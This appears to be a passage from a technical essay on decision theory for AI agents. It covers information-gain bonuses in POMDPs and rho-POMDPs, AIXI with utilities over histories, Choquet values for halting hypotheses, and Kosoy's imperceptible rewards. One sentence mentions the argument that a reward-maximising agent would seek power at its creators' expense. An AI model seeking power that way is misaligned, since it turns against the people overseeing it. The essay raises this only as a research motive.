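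Away from the limit, information gain can partly make up for the standard version's mistake. In the door example, the agent expects to learn one bit from seeing which room it is in. With powers of 2 again, this bit outweighs the 0.1 difference in expected reward if β is below 10. The agent then takes the uncertain door, sees the room and presses the correct button, so it earns more reward than an agent with sharper preferences.

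Wei derives a general result of this kind. It puts an upper bound on the reward an agent loses by planning as if it would learn nothing along the way, and this bound is smaller when the agent also values information. This is only modest support for expected free energy, because a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller loss. One assumption is that every step considered yields at least 2 nats of information (about 2.9 bits). That requires at least eight possible observations and excludes any task in which the agent eventually learns what it needs to know.

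### Whether information gain can be a reward

The reverse translation would express information gain as an ordinary reward. The natural setting is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent sees observations that depend on the state but not the state itself. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over possible states.

Suppose the soil under a plant is either damp or dry, and a sensor reveals which. The sensor provides 0.69 nats of information if the agent gives each possibility a probability of ½, and none if the agent is already certain. The expected value of a reward that depends on the state is linear in the agent's belief. A linear function that is 0 when the agent is certain of damp soil and when it is certain of dry soil is also 0 in between, so no such reward has an expected value equal to the information gain. Rewards for particular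 observations don't help, because *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) notes that they can easily be rewritten as rewards for states.

*A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, by Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, introduced ρ-POMDPs to cover such cases by letting the reward depend on the agent's belief. The belief is a record of the past, so including it in the state is a form of state augmentation that makes the reward Markov. But this record depends on the agent's starting belief and its model of the sensor. Two agents with different models can gain different amounts of information from the same readings, so a reward written in terms of the readings works only for a known model.

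One can also keep an ordinary reward and add actions. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) lets the agent predict the hidden state and rewards it for being right. For example, if the agent gets a reward of 1 for correctly naming the soil damp or dry, and it believes the soil is damp with probability b, its best prediction has an expected reward equal to the larger of b and 1 − b. A suitable set of predictions can reproduce any piecewise-linear, convex belief reward, with exactly the same value function.

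Information gain is smoothly curved, so expressing it as a reward for predictions requires infinitely many possible predictions. Suppose the agent ends by reporting a probability for each state, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true state. Its best report is its actual belief, and its expected reward is then minus the entropy of that belief. If the hidden state never changes, the expected information gains add up to the entropy of the starting belief minus the expected entropy of the final one. Rewarding the final report therefore ranks plans the same way as rewarding information gain at every step.

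*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) proves that minimising the recursive form of expected free energy is equivalent to solving a ρ-POMDP that adds the information gain, in nats, to the reward with a weight of 1. The result covers tasks in which tests and movements leave the hidden state unchanged, such as inspecting a bridge or scanning a patient, but not tests that alter what they measure, such as a biopsy.

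Cooper and Velasquez present the fixed weight as an advantage, because the designer doesn't have to tune it. But the designer still has to choose a scale for the rewards. Suppose using the soil sensor reduces reward by 0.5 and its reading affects no later decision. The agent uses it, because 0.69 is more than 0.5. If the designer multiplies all rewards and penalties by 10, the reduction becomes 5 and the agent doesn't use the sensor. An ordinary reward maximiser wouldn't use the sensor at either scale, and multiplying its rewards by a positive constant never changes its behaviour. Wei makes a similar point about the recursive version, which already plans how to use new information, so the extra term may distract it unless the preferences are strong enough.

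The experiments show both effects. In one task, an agent could inspect four options before choosing one. Adding a bonus for information gain raised its average reward from 5.65 to 6.27 and its rate of correct choices from 69.6% to 87.3%. The agent planned only two steps ahead with or without the bonus. An agent that planned to the end would need no bonus to maximise expected reward. In another task, the agent had to diagnose faults in eight components. The bonus raised its accuracy from 73.0% to 87.9%, but lowered its average reward from −17.85 to −20.60.

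### AIXI with a utility over histories

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent for environments it knows nothing about in advance. It considers every program that might be generating its observations and rewards, gives shorter programs higher starting probabilities, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. No computer could do these calculations exactly, so AIXI serves as a theoretical standard.

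*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories. The environment then needs to supply only observations, and the goal is part of the agent's specification. One motive is the argument that an agent maximising an external reward signal would seek power, even at its creators' expense.

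Continuity here is a condition on histories, unlike the vNM axiom of the same name, which concerns lotteries. It requires the range of utilities a history could still end up with to shrink to a single value as the history grows longer. A discounted sum with γ = ½ and rewards between 0 and 1 meets this condition, because everything after the first ten steps can add at most 1/512. The goal of always staying at the dock does not, because the robot could still leave after a million steps there.

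Every continuous utility function can still be written as a constant plus a telescoping sum of history-dependent rewards, where the reward at each step is the increase in the lowest utility still possible given the history so far. The generalisation removes the need for the environment to supply the reward.

Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can press a button at any step t, and the first press earns 1 − 1/t, with no discounting.

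| First press | Utility |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 0.5 |
| Step 10 | 0.9 |
| Step 100 | 0.99 |
| Never | 0 |

No matter when the agent plans to press, pressing one step later would be better, but never pressing is as bad as pressing immediately. The utility is discontinuous because a finite history without a press, however long, could still earn almost 1, while an endless one earns 0.

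This agent satisfies the vNM axioms and its preferences do not change over time, unlike those of the naive agent that kept waiting for a slightly larger reward. It can get within 0.001 of the upper limit by committing to step 1,000, but committing to a later step would always be better. Continuity guarantees an optimal policy but isn't necessary for one. If pressing earned 1 at every step, the utility would still be discontinuous, yet pressing at once would be optimal.

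Continuity also rules out unbounded utilities, since the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. Unbounded utilities cause a more serious problem for an agent like AIXI. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proves under certain assumptions that if the utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The agent then cannot compare any two policies to find the best one.

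### Hypotheses that stop making predictions

Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output, so their probabilities for the next observation add up to less than 1. This problem is easy to miss with a reward sum, because the agent can add up the rewards it has received so far. A utility function over complete histories requires a decision about what the missing probability means. One interpretation is that it is the probability that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it instead as ignorance about what happens next.

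Under their proposal, the agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability among possible continuations and uses the one with the lowest expected utility. The Choquet integral, which generalises the ordinary average to probabilities that don't add up properly, gives this lowest value.

The choice can reverse a decision. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the program has a 50% chance of stopping before it gives the reward. The weights on successive rewards are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

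| Policy | Value if stopping means death | Value if stopping means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | ⅔ | 4/3 |

Under the death interpretation, the agent receives no further reward. Under the ignorance interpretation, it assumes the worst rewards the environment allows. Since the only possible rewards here are 1 and 2, it expects at least 1 at every later step. If a reward of 0 were also possible, the worst continuation would give no reward, and both interpretations would give ⅔. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations agree whenever rewards are never negative and can be 0, so the usual value function of AIXI is a special case of the Choquet integral.

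Choquet values have the advantage that, under suitable conditions on the utility and the environment, an algorithm can approximate them ever more closely from below. This is not generally true under the death interpretation if rewards can be negative. Choquet values can still be written as ordinary expected utilities by giving each unfinished history the utility of its worst continuation. The reverse translation is not always possible, because if all rewards are negative, death is better than any continuation and so cannot be given the utility of the worst one. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

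### Rewards that the agent never sees

A goal may also concern facts that do not appear in the agent's history. Vanessa Kosoy's essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to prevent malaria in Africa. She wants to save lives, but will probably never see whether she has.

One can translate such a goal into an ordinary reward by replacing the true reward with its expected value given everything the agent has observed. This preserves the expected utility of every policy, and therefore their ranking, because averaging in stages gives the same result as averaging all at once.

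The translation does not preserve Bayesian regret, a common measure of how well an agent learns. Regret compares the agent's expected utility with that of a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. Suppose Alice donates to one of two charities at every step. One saves lives, for a reward of 1, and the other does nothing, for a reward of 0. She thinks each is equally likely to be the effective one, and she never receives evidence about which it is. With γ = ½, the values are as follows.

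| | True reward | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Value of any policy for Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Value for a reference agent that knows which charity works | 2 | 1 |
| Regret | 1 | 0 |

With the expected reward, each donation counts as ½ whichever charity receives it, so the reference agent's knowledge is useless and Alice has nothing left to learn. With the true reward, she loses half of the achievable value and no learning algorithm can help her. Each policy has the same value in both formalisms, but the task is learnable only with the expected reward. Some goals in temporal logic led to a similar difference in learnability, for a different reason.

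To make learning possible, Kosoy lets rewards depend only on differences the agent could in principle detect. An instrumental state is a complete description of how the environment would respond to anything the agent might do. Two hidden states that would always produce the same observations count as one instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. The reward must also vary continuously, and the reward of a mixture of states must be the average of their rewards, as expected utility requires. Information gain is not linear in the agent's belief, so it cannot be a reward of this kind.

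Kosoy proves that for every such reward there is an experiment, certain to end, whose result gives on average the correct reward for the state in which the experiment began. The experiment may destroy that state. In her example, an agent controls machinery that makes paperclips inside a closed box. The agent can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery move wildly and ruins the paperclips. It therefore has to look often enough to learn which controls work, and then leave the shutter closed.

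She also proves a limit on regret for tasks in which the agent observes the state but does not know what that state is worth. For example, a robot sorting gold and silver balls by weight can see whether each ball is gold or silver, but must weigh some to learn which metal is heavier. The result assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake and that its experiments take a limited time on average.

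The theorem allows rewards that depend on the observed history as well as the instrumental state. Kosoy points out that such rewards can make any policy optimal, whatever the agent's starting beliefs, much as the indicator reward does. She suggests that rewards depending only on the instrumental state are a better model of goal-directed behaviour, because being optimal for one of them seems to be a stronger condition.
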